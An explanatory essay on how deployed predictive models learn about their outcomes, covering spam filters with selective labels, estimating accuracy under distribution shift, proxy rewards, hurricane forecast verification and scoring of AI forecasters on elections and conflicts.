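# Feedback on outcomes for deployed predictive and decision-making models

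## What a deployed model is told about its results

Banks, hospitals, courts, schools and software companies use statistical models to predict what will happen in individual cases, and often to decide what to do about them. Builders fit these models to past cases whose results they know, but after a model is released, how much anyone learns about its mistakes on new cases varies widely. A weather service knows within days where a hurricane went, while a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. What people learn about the results, for which cases and how soon, limits how well they can notice and correct the model's mistakes.

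In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil complains that many scoring systems get no useful feedback. Her first example is IMPACT, a tool that the public schools of Washington, D.C., adopted to rate teachers. Half of the rating for Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, came from a "value-added" model, which estimates how much of the yearly change in pupils' test scores is due to the teacher. In 2011 the district dismissed her and 205 others for low scores, although her principal and her pupils' parents had praised her work. O'Neil writes of the district, "But how does it ever learn if it was right? It doesn't." The dismissals even seemed to confirm the ratings, because they removed 206 teachers who had been labeled bad.

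Some evidence cast doubt on Wysocki's score. Many of her pupils came from a school where 29 percent of children had tested at an advanced reading level, five times the district average, yet she found that many of them struggled with simple sentences. Newspapers later reported high rates of erased answers on the tests at 41 schools, including that one. If somebody had inflated the earlier scores, an honest result a year later would look like a decline under Wysocki. A district official called the erasures "suggestive" but let the decision stand.

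O'Neil's complaint contains two problems. By dismissing a teacher, the district lost any chance of seeing how her next class would have done. For the teachers it kept, the next year brought only another score from the same model. More scores would have reduced the noise that comes with classes of 25 or 30 pupils, which O'Neil also objects to, but they would not have provided an independent check on whether the model measured good teaching.

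She contrasts the Washington schools with baseball, where teams play twelve or thirteen games a day from April to October, so analysts can compare each prediction with a result and investigate the misses. Most systems in use fall somewhere between the two, with some feedback on some of their cases after a delay. A spam filter is a convenient example because it gets nearly every kind of feedback.

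### What comes back to a spam filter

A spam filter reads a message and delivers it to the inbox or holds it in the spam folder. The *outcome*, or *label*, is whether the message really was spam. In *The War Against Spam*, a short account of Gmail's defences, Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen define spam as anything the user does not want, and point out that some people want a given bulk mailing while others do not. The label therefore depends on the recipient as well as the text.

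Under *full feedback*, the filter learns the outcome for every message, whatever it did with the message. This happens mostly in laboratory tests. The spam track of TREC, a long-running series of public tests for text-search software, simulated full feedback with an ideal user who supplies the correct classification immediately after each decision. Real users, as Cormack notes in *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* (2006), read their mail in batches some time later. A further test therefore used *delayed feedback*, in which the outcome arrives after the filter has dealt with further cases. It held back each label for a random interval, which averaged 500 to 1,000 messages depending on the collection. Nine groups entered filters, and with a few exceptions these did worse under delay. Delay is separate from completeness, since a filter can receive every label but receive it late.

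Real users, unlike the ideal user, notice one kind of mistake more easily than the other. They see spam that reaches the inbox and can click a button to report it, but they may never see a wanted message in the spam folder. Feedback like this is called *selective labels*, meaning that people see outcomes only for cases that received one of the possible decisions, in this case delivery to the inbox. Taylor and colleagues say that many Gmail users hardly ever look in the spam folder to report good mail.

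Consumer surveys suggest that labels for held mail are scarce rather than wholly absent. In a survey published by the DMA, a British marketing trade body, 77 percent of respondents said they check the junk folder at least once a week and 5 percent said they never do. MediaPost, a trade outlet, reported a survey by the email company ZeroBounce in which 14 percent said they never look and another 25 percent said they look a few times a year. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people who glance down the folder may not spot the one wanted message and click "Not spam".

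Scarce feedback alone makes a lack of complaints hard to interpret. Taylor and colleagues say in their abstract that users rarely feel the need to check their spam folder, and they take this as a demonstration of high precision, meaning that nearly everything the filter holds is spam. That may well be so, but users who never look in the folder would not complain even if it held a good deal of wanted mail. Google shows each bulk sender the percentage of its messages that reached engaged recipients' inboxes and that the recipients then marked as spam. Its help pages explain that a high rate may suddenly fall to 0 because Gmail has started sending the messages to the spam folder, so recipients report nothing in the inbox.

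One-sided labels also distort learning. The first example in *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) is a spam filter whose users never check held mail. The paper warns that such feedback can cripple algorithms that adjust only after a mistake, such as the perceptron, a simple classifier that shifts its weights after each error. The only visible mistakes are delivered spam, so every correction pushes the weights towards holding more mail. As the filter holds more, fewer outcomes are visible.

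The 2006 TREC organisers considered testing filters with some labels permanently missing but decided against it, arguing that incomplete labels amount to a smaller training set. That holds if labels go missing at random. If the filter's own decisions determine which labels go missing, the remaining data also differs systematically from the missing data, and collecting more of it does not fill the gap. *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2007) describes a form of partial feedback added the next year, in which the filter received labels for only a subset of recipients, to model users who never report errors. Which labels were missing depended on the recipient, not on the filter's decisions. In another test that year, the filter could request labels for a small quota of messages. This is closer to a remedy, because a filter can use its requests on mail it would otherwise have held. Statisticians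 also have other ways to recover or bound selectively missing outcomes.

Labels for delivered mail can also be misleading. Suppose that a new spam campaign reaches 1,000 inboxes and 400 recipients report it. An engineer who treats unreported messages as good mail will then add 600 copies of the spam to the training data as examples of good mail. Taylor and colleagues worry about this case, in which fewer than half of the recipients report a campaign, and say that they use a number of heuristics to choose training messages and reduce the problem. They also considered sorting the spam folder by the filter's score to help users find wrongly held mail, but the scores would have been very useful to spammers who test whether their own messages get through.

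*Bandit feedback* reports only the result of the action taken, so it is less informative than any of the feedback described above. The term comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler who pulls one lever sees what it pays but doesn't learn what the others would have paid. Suppose the filter has a third possible action, delivering a message with a warning, and the engineers record only whether the user came to harm. If a user sees the warning and doesn't click a fraudulent link, nobody knows whether that user would have clicked it without the warning. That unseen result is a *counterfactual outcome*. A label would be more informative, because once someone establishes that the message was fraudulent, the engineers can use a table of costs to score all three actions, including the two the filter did not take.

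### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

The company that runs a filter has every message and every decision on file, but it cannot work out how accurate the filter is from these records alone, however many it has. It needs other information, such as reports from users.

The filter's accuracy cannot be calculated from messages and decisions alone, because it also depends on whether the recipients had signed up for the newsletters that the filter held. The same thousand messages and decisions could occur whether or not they had signed up. A formula that uses only the messages and decisions would give the same accuracy in both cases, so it would be wrong in at least one.

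Let $x$ be a message, $y$ its label and $f(x)$ the filter's decision. Accuracy is the average, over incoming messages, of $P(y = f(x) \mid x)$. The files determine how often each kind of $x$ arrives and what $f$ does with it, but not $P(y \mid x)$. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that, for an arbitrary classifier, one can estimate accuracy on new data if and only if labelled old data, unlabelled new data and some assumption about how the world has changed together determine $P(y \mid x)$ for the new data. It follows that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of change.

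The problem persists even if only two kinds of change are possible. Suppose a crude filter holds every message that contains a link. In a past batch of 1,000 messages, all labelled by users, 500 were spam and all of these had links, as did 125 of the 500 good messages. A new batch of 1,000 arrives without labels, and only 400 messages contain a link. Two explanations would fit the new batch perfectly. Under *covariate shift*, a message with a link is as likely to be spam as before, but such messages have become rarer. Under *label shift*, spam and good mail each look the same as before, but there is less spam.

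| | Held, spam | Held, good | Delivered, good | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past mail, labels known | 500 | 125 | 375 | 87.5% |
| New mail under covariate shift | 320 | 80 | 600 | 92% |
| New mail under label shift | 200 | 200 | 600 | 80% |

The spam folder contains the same 400 messages under both explanations. The filter has improved if the first is true, but if the second is true it has got worse, and half of those messages are not spam.

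Methods that estimate accuracy without labels deal with this problem by assuming covariate shift, label shift, or something similar. According to *Suitability Filter* (2025), early approaches mostly relied on the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its preferred answer. The link filter, fitted to past mail, assigns 80 percent to "spam" for a message with a link and 100 percent to "good" for a message without one. Its average confidence over the new batch is 92 percent. As an estimate of accuracy, this is correct under covariate shift but twelve points too high under label shift, and the unlabeled messages don't show which shift occurred.

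For label shift, *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) makes the opposite assumption, that the distribution of messages within each class stays the same and only the class frequencies change. The method first estimates the new frequencies, here one fifth spam and four fifths good, where both used to be a half. It then multiplies each old probability by the ratio of the new frequency to the old, a correction that would be wrong under covariate shift. For a message with a link, "spam" gets 0.8 × 0.4 and "good" gets 0.2 × 1.6. Both equal 0.32, so the message is now equally likely to be spam or good, which matches the bottom row of the table.

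Other methods rely on other assumptions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) lists several, including one that needs the user to specify roughly which features have shifted, one that takes the new label frequencies as known, and one that requires the features to be independent of one another given the label. The paper's own method is less restrictive, allowing labels and features to shift together, but it assumes that only a few features shift. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents a more recent tool, MOVAL, which tunes a calibration parameter on labelled validation data and applies it unchanged to the unlabelled data. The paper acknowledges that this is an assumption, since finding the ideal parameter would require labels from deployment. It offers MOVAL as a monitoring aid, with no guarantee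 under arbitrary change.

A modest number of real labels improves an error estimate more than a cleverer formula does. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) has a second model guess the labels of the plentiful unlabelled cases, computes the error rate from those guesses, and corrects it using the few cases whose true labels are available. Suppose the error rate computed from the guesses is 5 percent overall. On 200 properly labelled messages, the guesses give an error rate of 4 percent, but the true rate is 9 percent. The guesses understate the error rate by about 5 points, so the corrected estimate is 10 percent. This works only if the 200 messages resemble the whole stream, as a random sample labelled by a paid reader would. Messages that users happened to report are unsuitable because hardly any of them come from the spam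 folder.

### Labels and rewards

Everything so far concerns *supervised learning*, in which people fit a model to past cases whose outcomes they know. Training looks for the parameters that minimize the average loss over those cases, where the loss measures the distance between prediction and label. In *reinforcement learning*, the system is in some situation $s_t$ at each step $t$ and takes an action $a_t$. It receives a number $r_t$, the *reward*, and the situation changes to $s_{t+1}$ with a probability that depends on both $s_t$ and $a_t$. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation, and training looks for a policy that maximizes the total reward.

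A label gives the right answer, so it can be used to score any answer the model might have given, whereas a reward scores only the action the system took. This is bandit feedback again, except that the action also affects what happens next. A baseball manager who brings in a right-handed pitcher to face a particular batter sees how that pitcher does, but not how the previous one would have done. He also has one fewer pitcher for the rest of the game, because a player who has left cannot return, so the best choice for this batter may be a poor one with four innings to go.

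Spam filtering is also sequential, but supervised training ignores this and assumes that future mail will resemble current mail. Taylor and colleagues describe a concerted spam campaign as a game of moves and counter-moves in which the source and content of the spam can change hourly. As filters came to rely on checks of the sender's identity, spammers began to send through reputable free mail services that pass those checks.

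Predictions can have such effects even when nobody thinks of them as actions. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) showed how small random changes to a live system's predictions can reveal whether the system is causing the behaviour it predicts. The general theory is called performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) connects it to reinforcement learning by treating the release of a model as the action and the population's response as the next situation.

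O'Neil's question of how a system would ever learn that it was wrong takes a different form in reinforcement learning. The designers must write a rule that turns events into numbers, and the rule covers every case, including those where nothing seems to happen. The model therefore always receives a reward, even if it is zero, but the reward may not measure the right thing. Suppose the designers of a spam filter subtract one point for every complaint about delivered spam and count everything else as zero. Every message then produces a reward, but the problem of selective labels remains, because the rule records the unobserved outcomes of held messages as zeros. The best possible policy under this rule is to hold all mail. The complaint rate that Google shows to bulk senders would behave in the same way if somebody used it as a target.

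How a model was trained is a poor guide to whether it keeps learning after release. Developers often train a policy using rewards in a simulator or on old records, fix its parameters and release the frozen copy, which changes only when they train and release another. A filter built by supervised learning may keep adjusting after release. Taylor and colleagues report that Gmail's reputation scores for senders change in response to users' clicks, sometimes very quickly, and Google describes its spam filters generally as machine learning powered by user feedback.

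### Optimal in the model

To choose a policy, a designer needs an estimate of how situations respond to actions, which the literature calls the dynamics, and a reward. Write $\hat{P}$ for the estimated dynamics and $R$ for the reward. The policy that is *optimal in the model* is

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P},\,\pi}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

in words, the policy with the highest expected total reward if the world behaves as $\hat{P}$ describes it. A model that only predicts is the one-step case: the best decision is the one with the lowest expected loss under the predicted probabilities. The definition contains no reference to how the world actually behaves or to how anyone actually fares. Three gaps can open between the optimal policy in this sense and the policy that does people the most good.

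Wrong dynamics are the most familiar of these problems. Suppose the link filter loses 3 points for holding a good message and 1 point for delivering spam. If a message is spam with probability $p$, the expected loss is $3(1-p)$ for holding it and $p$ for delivering it, so the filter should hold messages with $p$ above 0.75. The filter's estimate for messages with links is 0.8, so it holds them. For the 400 such messages in the new batch, that estimate gives an expected loss of 240 points for holding them and 320 for delivering them. If label shift has occurred, 200 of the 400 are good, and holding them all loses 600 points, where delivering them would have lost 200. The optimisation is correct, but it uses an outdated estimate. Sequential problems leave more room for error because the designer must also estimate what would follow from actions that nobody took in the recorded situations.

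A *proxy* reward creates a gap even when the dynamics are right. Nobody can observe the 3 points and the 1 point directly, so designers use something they can count, such as complaints. O'Neil's main example is money. A firm that tunes a model to find customers for expensive payday loans sees revenue grow and concludes that the model works, so profits become "a stand-in, or proxy, for truth". A lender that predicts more precisely who is desperate enough to accept bad terms gets closer to the optimum but does borrowers more harm.

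The reward can also leave out people and effects. Even a perfect measure of what recipients want would omit the small business whose invoices keep landing in its customers' spam folders. O'Neil illustrates the general point with family dinners. She, her children and an imagined North Korean planner would each define a successful menu differently, so the best menu depends on whose definition is used. The omission is often systematic. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, observes that the visible errors in lending are unpaid loans, which mainly hurt the lender, while the invisible errors are refusals of people who would have repaid, which mainly hurt the applicants. When nobody records people's outcomes, their losses are also the easiest to leave out of the reward. After leaving her school in Washington, Wysocki found a job within days at a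 school in an affluent Virginia district. The value-added model did not account for her former school's loss of a teacher whom its principal rated highly.

Feedback can expose wrong dynamics, at least in part. If a policy receives less reward than its designers predicted, comparing the two figures will show the discrepancy, but only for the actions the policy takes. Checking other actions requires trying them, so a spam filter would have to deliver some suspected spam on purpose. A proxy or an omission may produce no such discrepancy. For example, a spam filter that holds all mail receives no complaints, as its designers' model predicted.

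## Forecasts of hurricanes and world events

Hurricane forecasts are in daily use and get close to full feedback. The US National Hurricane Center issues a new forecast every six hours for each tropical cyclone in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Each forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and its maximum wind at eight times from 12 to 120 hours ahead. Within five days, the forecasters can measure how far the storm was from each predicted position.

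### How the Center scores its forecasts

After each season the Center's staff go back over all the data on every storm and produce a "best track", a record of its position and strength at six-hour intervals. Track error is the shortest distance over the Earth's surface between the forecast position and the best-track position for the same time. Intensity error is the difference between the forecast and recorded maximum winds, ignoring its sign. Because storms are harder to forecast in some seasons than in others, the Center also compares its track errors with those of CLIPER5, a simple statistical model that uses past storms and the current storm's motion but no information about the state of the atmosphere. If $e_b$ is the baseline's error and $e_f$ the forecast's, the *skill* of the forecast in percent is

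$$100 \times \frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b}.$$

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecast Verification Report* that the official three-day Atlantic forecasts in 2025 missed by an average of 85 nautical miles, compared with 294 for CLIPER5, which is a skill of 71 percent. The Center also uses its errors to draw the forecast cone that the public sees. The cone is based on circles that would have contained two-thirds of the errors over the previous five years, and for 2026 the Center cut the radius of the five-day Atlantic circle by 7 percent, to 200 nautical miles.

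This works because a forecast doesn't change the storm's path, even if it predicts a landfall in Florida and half the coast evacuates. The Center can therefore score every forecast of that storm against the best track, including those from a dozen rival models and those that nobody acted on. Developers can also test a new model on storms that occurred before the model existed. Forecasts can affect deaths and damage by changing who evacuates, but the track and intensity scores don't include those outcomes.

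The feedback still has gaps, because the Center scores a forecast only if the system was a tropical or subtropical cyclone both when the forecast began and at the time it was for. In 2025 it issued 240 Atlantic forecasts and could score 215 of them at 12 hours but only 64 at 120 hours. If forecasters expect a storm to last five days and it dies after three, the Center doesn't score their five-day position. The best track also depends partly on judgement. Analysts deliberately smooth out short wobbles, which can put the recorded centre 5 or 10 miles from where the eye was. That is small next to the average five-day error of 162 nautical miles, but it is a noticeable share of the 20-mile error at 12 hours.

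### Google DeepMind's model in 2025 and 2026

The Center first used AI models in live forecasting in 2025. The most successful came from Google's AI laboratory, which trained it on global weather data and on records of nearly 5,000 past storms, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). The model produces an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that differ from one another to reflect the uncertainty, and the Center scores their average. These are the average track errors for 2025, in nautical miles, from Cangialosi and colleagues:

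| Hours ahead | Atlantic, Center | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, Center | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, the model's advantage was 18 percent at three days and disappeared by five. In the Pacific, it had no advantage at one day but a 22 percent advantage at five. I would not read much into this contrast, because the five-day figures rest on only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, many of them for the same few storms. The model and the Center forecast wind speed about equally well in the Atlantic, but the Center did better at every lead time in the Pacific.

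The 2026 figures are preliminary. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, compiled errors up to September 6 across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) uses his data to report that DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30 percent lower than the Center's at five days, and that the two were about equal on wind speed. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports that the model was still ahead on track in mid-October. Three days before Hurricane Isaias reached Destin, Florida, the model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the leading physics-based ensembles predicted landfall too far west and at least a day late. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) notes that Isaias was the year's only Atlantic hurricane,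 so most of the evidence on strong storms comes from the Pacific.

### When the lowest error is not the best warning

The Center's forecasters can consult DeepMind's output before they write their own forecast, but they don't simply copy it, partly because they care about more than average error. A model's forecast may swing back and forth every six hours, and officials can't keep reversing evacuation orders to match. Local 10 explains that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadier forecasts. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track errors were well below the Center's, but its forecasts jumped erratically at first, while the Center's moved gradually east. Franklin thought the official forecast had converged on the right track sooner.

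Extremes are a more serious problem. Suppose a storm is equally likely to peak at 60 knots or at 120, depending on details that nobody can measure in advance. A forecast of 90 knots has a squared error of 900 either way, while a forecast of 120 has an average squared error of 1,800. A model trained to minimize squared error will therefore predict a peak of 90 knots, which will not occur, and an emergency planner who reads the forecast will not learn that the storm could reach 120.

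*Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* (Philippé, Van den Bleeken and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts that shows how much a model's storm forecasts depend on its training. The basic model predicts the weather six hours ahead. In the usual second stage of training, called rollout, the model repeatedly takes its own output as the next input, up to 72 hours ahead, and the loss averages the errors over those steps. Fine detail is hard to predict days ahead, so the model can lower its loss by leaving the detail out. The model trained with rollout was more accurate in general and tracked storms well, but it badly underestimated their strength. A version trained without rollout kept most of the gain in track accuracy and predicted central pressure better than the physics-based model beyond 36 hours, though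 its general scores were somewhat worse.

Cyclone Mocha, which struck Myanmar in 2023, is one example. Its observed minimum pressure was 944 hectopascals, and lower pressure means a stronger storm. Four days ahead, the version without rollout predicted 946, the physics-based model 959 and the version with rollout 971. The version with rollout had the best general accuracy score of the three but made the worst prediction here.

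Developers can also correct such a bias afterwards, because the outcome of every storm is eventually known. The European Centre's AI model underestimated winds by almost 29 knots on average in 2025. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, trained a second model on that model's errors for storms from 2016 to 2024. The correction reduced the bias to about 2 knots on the 2025 storms, which they had kept out of the training data. For storms that strengthened by at least 30 knots in a day, the average error fell from around 70 knots to 23. The corrected forecasts still underestimated some of the highest peaks.

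Forecasting the whole range of possibilities is a better answer to the planner's problem. Google DeepMind increased its ensemble from 50 forecasts per storm in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026 to capture rare events. If an event has a 1 in 200 chance and the forecasts are independent draws, an ensemble of 50 has a 78 percent chance of containing no example of it, compared with less than 1 percent for an ensemble of 1,000.

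Scoring forecasts only on the extremes that occurred can make good forecasts look biased. In the example of the storm that may peak at 60 or 120 knots, 90 is the correct average, but an analyst who looks only at storms that reached 120 will find the 90-knot forecast 30 knots too low every time. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to an earlier finding that AI weather models cannot predict record-breaking weather. The models in that study each gave a single forecast, and the analysis concentrated on records that did occur. A fair test also has to include false alarms, because a forecaster judged only on disasters does best by always predicting disaster.

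AI ensembles have done well in tests that include record-breaking weather, at least for heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, examined heat records over land in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 percent of the records lay above every member of the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, against 9 to 17 percent for DeepMind's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction brought the physics-based ensemble down to 9 to 16 percent, but partly by predicting too many records. Three days ahead, only 72 records occurred for every 100 that the corrected forecasts implied, compared with about 97 for every 100 that WeatherNext 2 implied. For wind, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the advantage of AI models shrank for more extreme records and longer lead times. They also found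 that the ranking of some single-forecast models reversed when they used a different reconstruction of past weather, so even weather outcomes are partly estimates.

### Probabilities for elections and wars

Elections, inflation figures and ceasefires also have outcomes that people can look up afterwards, and several companies now sell forecasts of them made by language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Each forecast is a probability, and the usual measure of its error is the *Brier score*, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast that gives a candidate an 80 percent chance of winning scores 0.04 if she wins and 0.64 if she loses. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

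The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If someone believes that the probability is $q$ and reports $p$, the score she should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Only the first term depends on what she reports, and it is smallest when $p = q$. If she believes the chance is 70 percent, she expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70, 0.25 from saying 50 and 0.30 from saying 100. Statisticians call a score *proper* when forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The absolute difference between $p$ and $o$ is not proper, because she would expect 0.42 from saying 70 and only 0.30 from saying 100.

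Developers can use the same score as a reward in reinforcement learning. They take questions that were resolved after the model's original training data ends, supply only news from before each answer was known, and have the model reason to a probability several times. Each attempt receives a reward of $-(p-o)^2$, and training makes the reasoning behind the better attempts more likely. Suppose three attempts give 50, 70 and 90 percent and the event happens. Their rewards are −0.25, −0.09 and −0.01, so this question pushes the model towards the third attempt even if 70 percent was the best estimate from the evidence. A large set of questions evens out this luck, because a model that gives 90 percent too often will also receive many rewards of −0.81 when events don't happen.

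Every resolved question has a label, so the developers have more than bandit feedback, even though this is reinforcement learning. They need rewards because nobody can label the right chain of reasoning. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model this way on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events. The model matched the accuracy of OpenAI's o1.

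### Results against experts and markets

ForecastBench compares language models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's "market" questions come from prediction markets, while software generates its "dataset" questions from databases of conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty because forecasters don't all answer the same questions. In 2025 the superforecasters still led with an adjusted score of 0.081, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). By July 2026 the institute had concluded that several AI systems probably matched them. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one of these systems, Cassi,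 which breaks a question into sub-questions and searches for recent information. Several models then make forecasts, and another model weighs their reasoning to produce the final one.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the superforecasters answered their questions once, in mid-2024, and that the AI systems have since answered entirely different ones. It adds that the superforecasters still lead on market questions in one of the leaderboards, by 80.3 to 75.8, on an index where 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. A superforecaster in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that if the organisers keep testing new systems, one will eventually pass by chance.

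A direct contest between people and machines avoids the problem of the old baseline. Metaculus, a forecasting website, pits ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points a question, a margin far too small to distinguish from luck. Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the site's open tournament, AI agents held five of the top ten places in August, de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. He works with one of the companies that make these agents, and a year earlier he had written that such systems could not compete. On these results, the best AI forecasters are about level with the best people on questions of this kind.

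Market prices are a harder standard. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current price, which is already a good forecast, and can repeat it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 forecasters with the prices they had received. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none did better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest. Without the correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters with no edge would appear to beat the price at the usual 5 percent threshold. A good score on these questions may therefore reflect the market price more than the forecaster's skill.

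### Questions that nobody can score

Results like these cover only questions that have resolved. The institute waits 50 days before listing a new model because it needs about that long to estimate performance reliably. A forecast about 2040 cannot be scored until 2040, by which time the model's developers will have replaced it many times. The rewards used in training also come from questions that resolve within weeks or months, so it is uncertain whether the resulting skill extends to questions decades away.

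Forecasters also can't be scored on ambiguous questions. "Will relations between the two countries get worse?" has no agreed answer, so a question writer substitutes an event that can be checked, such as whether either country will expel an ambassador before June. A forecaster may predict the substitute well without being much use on the original question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains about gamesmanship in prediction markets' resolution criteria.

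Some forecasts change the event they predict, as hospital risk scores can change what happens to patients. Suppose a trusted model announces a 70 percent chance of a run on a bank. Depositors may rush to withdraw their money, making the forecast come true, or the central bank may step in and prevent the run. If the run is prevented, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49, worse than the 0.25 a 50 percent forecast would get, even though it may have been useful, and accurate when the model made it. The record contains only what happened after the warning. This problem mostly doesn't affect benchmarks, because hardly anyone acts on a bot's tournament entry, but it would affect a forecaster that governments consult.

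### Checking forecasts against each other

Even without outcomes, one can check forecasts for contradictions. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100 percent, and a war can't be more likely to start by 2030 than by 2035. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) generate sets of related questions automatically and measure a contradiction by the profit a bettor could make from it. Their example is a forecaster who gives each main US party a 60 percent chance of winning the presidency. A bettor could sell the forecaster a ticket on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20, and pay out $1 on the winning ticket.

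If one of the two parties is sure to win, the contradiction also guarantees a worse Brier score than forecasting 50 percent for each. Whoever wins, the two forecasts score 0.16 and 0.36, for a total of 0.52 instead of 0.50. The true probabilities add up to 100 percent and the stated ones to 120, so the forecasts' combined error must be at least 20 points, but the check doesn't show which forecast is wrong.

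A forecaster can pass every such check and still be wrong. For example, a forecaster who gives the eventual loser a 90 percent chance and the winner 10 percent is consistent, but has a total Brier score of 1.62 across the two forecasts. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent language models tended to have better Brier scores, so the checks are a useful early sign of accuracy on questions that won't resolve for years. I expect the link would weaken if developers trained models to pass the checks, since a model can become consistent by making all its forecasts agree with a mistaken one.

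### Forecasts about the policy not chosen

Alexander puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. These estimate what will happen *if* something else does, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Decision-makers want this kind of forecast, but half of it usually goes untested because only one of the alternatives happens.

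Suppose a consultancy gives policy A a 60 percent chance of success and policy B 50 percent. The government chooses A and eventually learns whether it succeeded, but B's outcome is now counterfactual, so the 50 percent forecast can never be checked. The consultancy could have believed that B had a 70 percent chance and understated it because another of its clients stood to profit from A, and its record on A would be the same as if it had reported B honestly.

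Even a forecaster with no stake in the policies can have a reason to lie, because lying can improve her score. Suppose she believes policy A has a 20 percent chance of success and policy B has a 30 percent chance. If she reports both honestly, the government picks B, and her expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If she says B has only a 10 percent chance, the government picks A, and her expected score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. She does better with A because she can predict its outcome with more confidence. The Brier score is still proper for each forecast taken separately, but her reports also determine which forecast is scored.

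Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder set out a remedy in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011). A decision market is a prediction market whose prices help to decide what to do. After seeing the forecasts, the decision-maker gives every option some chance of selection, draws one at random and carries it out. The forecaster's score for that option is then divided by the probability of having drawn it. If $\phi_i$ is the probability of choosing option $i$ and $S_i$ is the expected score of the forecast about it, the forecaster expects

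$$\sum_i \phi_i \cdot \frac{S_i}{\phi_i} = \sum_i S_i.$$

The selection probabilities cancel, so she gains nothing by influencing them, and each $S_i$ is best when she forecasts option $i$ honestly. If the government in the last example chooses its preferred policy with 90 percent probability and the other with 10 percent, honest forecasts have an expected total of 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37. If she lowers her forecast for B to 10 percent, the expected score for B rises to 0.25 and the total to 0.41, even though the government then prefers A.

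Randomizing means that the government must sometimes carry out the policy it thinks worse. With the consultancy's original figures, 60 percent for A and 50 for B, a 90/10 split lowers the overall chance of success from 60 percent to 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 59 percent. If B were a disaster, the average outcome would be much worse. The scores also become erratic. Dividing by 0.9 when A is drawn turns a score of 0.16 or 0.36 into 0.18 or 0.40, while dividing by 0.1 when B is drawn turns 0.25 into 2.5. A 99/1 split would raise the chance of success to 59.9 percent, but B's score would then be 25, and the rare draws of B would dominate the forecaster's record. Chen and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. A decision-maker who reduces the risk of carrying out an unwanted option faces a larger worst-case payment to the forecasters.

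Random choice also prevents confounding. Suppose a government adopts B only after reading in a confidential report that conditions favour it. B will then succeed more often when adopted than it would if the government adopted it regardless of the report, so an accurate forecast of "success if the government adopts B" would overstate the policy's own effect. A lottery makes the choice independent of the report.

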